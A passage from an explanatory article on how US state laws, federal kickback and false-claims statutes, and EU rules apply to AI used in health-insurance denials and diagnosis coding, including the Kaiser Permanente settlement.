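Insurers in Washington State must now report the percentage of denials made with the help of AI, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). A careful insurer could report 100% and a careless one a low percentage, and the figure doesn't show how often reviewers overrule the software. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires audit logs from the AI system, which might show that a threshold was changed, but it doesn't explicitly require insurers to record how long reviewers spend on a case.

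Human review seems to have helped in WISeR's Texas reviews, though it did little to correct the cost-based risk score. Requiring it makes a named person responsible, but whether that person corrects mistakes depends on their time, information and freedom to disagree.

### Kickbacks and false claims

Laws on payment come closest to addressing who profits. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer or accept something of value in return for ordering or recommending care that a federal health programme pays for. A drug company that pays for a prescribing alert, as in the Practice Fusion case, can break this law even if the alert is medically reasonable. But the statute targets payments that encourage care, which differ from a vendor's share of the savings when care is refused.

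The False Claims Act covers people who knowingly submit false claims for federal money or cause others to do so. The government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf and keep a share. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a hospital can't avoid liability by blaming its coding software. If a hospital's audits showed that most of the diagnoses the software suggested were unsupported, and the hospital kept billing for them, prosecutors would have a strong case. A vendor that designed its product to produce codes for unsupported diagnoses could be liable too.

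In January 2026, Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations about diagnosis codes for Medicare Advantage members. The government alleged that Kaiser searched patients' past records for possible diagnoses and pressed doctors to add them to visit notes, sometimes more than a year after the visit, even when the condition had nothing to do with it. It also alleged that Kaiser linked bonuses to targets for added diagnoses. Kaiser settled without a finding of liability. The alleged conduct took place between 2009 and 2018, before current AI tools existed, but software can now do the same search for far less money.

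Many disputed codes would be harder to prosecute. In the bowel surgery example, an auditor might reject the anaemia code, but a reasonable disagreement about a diagnosis isn't usually fraud. The Act also covers only government money, so private insurers have to challenge inflated bills through their contracts or other laws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance as high-risk. It does the same for AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and for AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. It doesn't specifically list AI that private insurers use to make decisions about an individual patient's treatment. Developers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias, and organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary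 training and authority. The Act doesn't require anyone to disclose who profits from a label.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for insurance and August 2027 for medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

An older EU law limits decisions made solely by automated means when they significantly affect someone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, an insurer whose reviewers nearly always followed a model's prediction couldn't avoid the law just by having a doctor sign each refusal.
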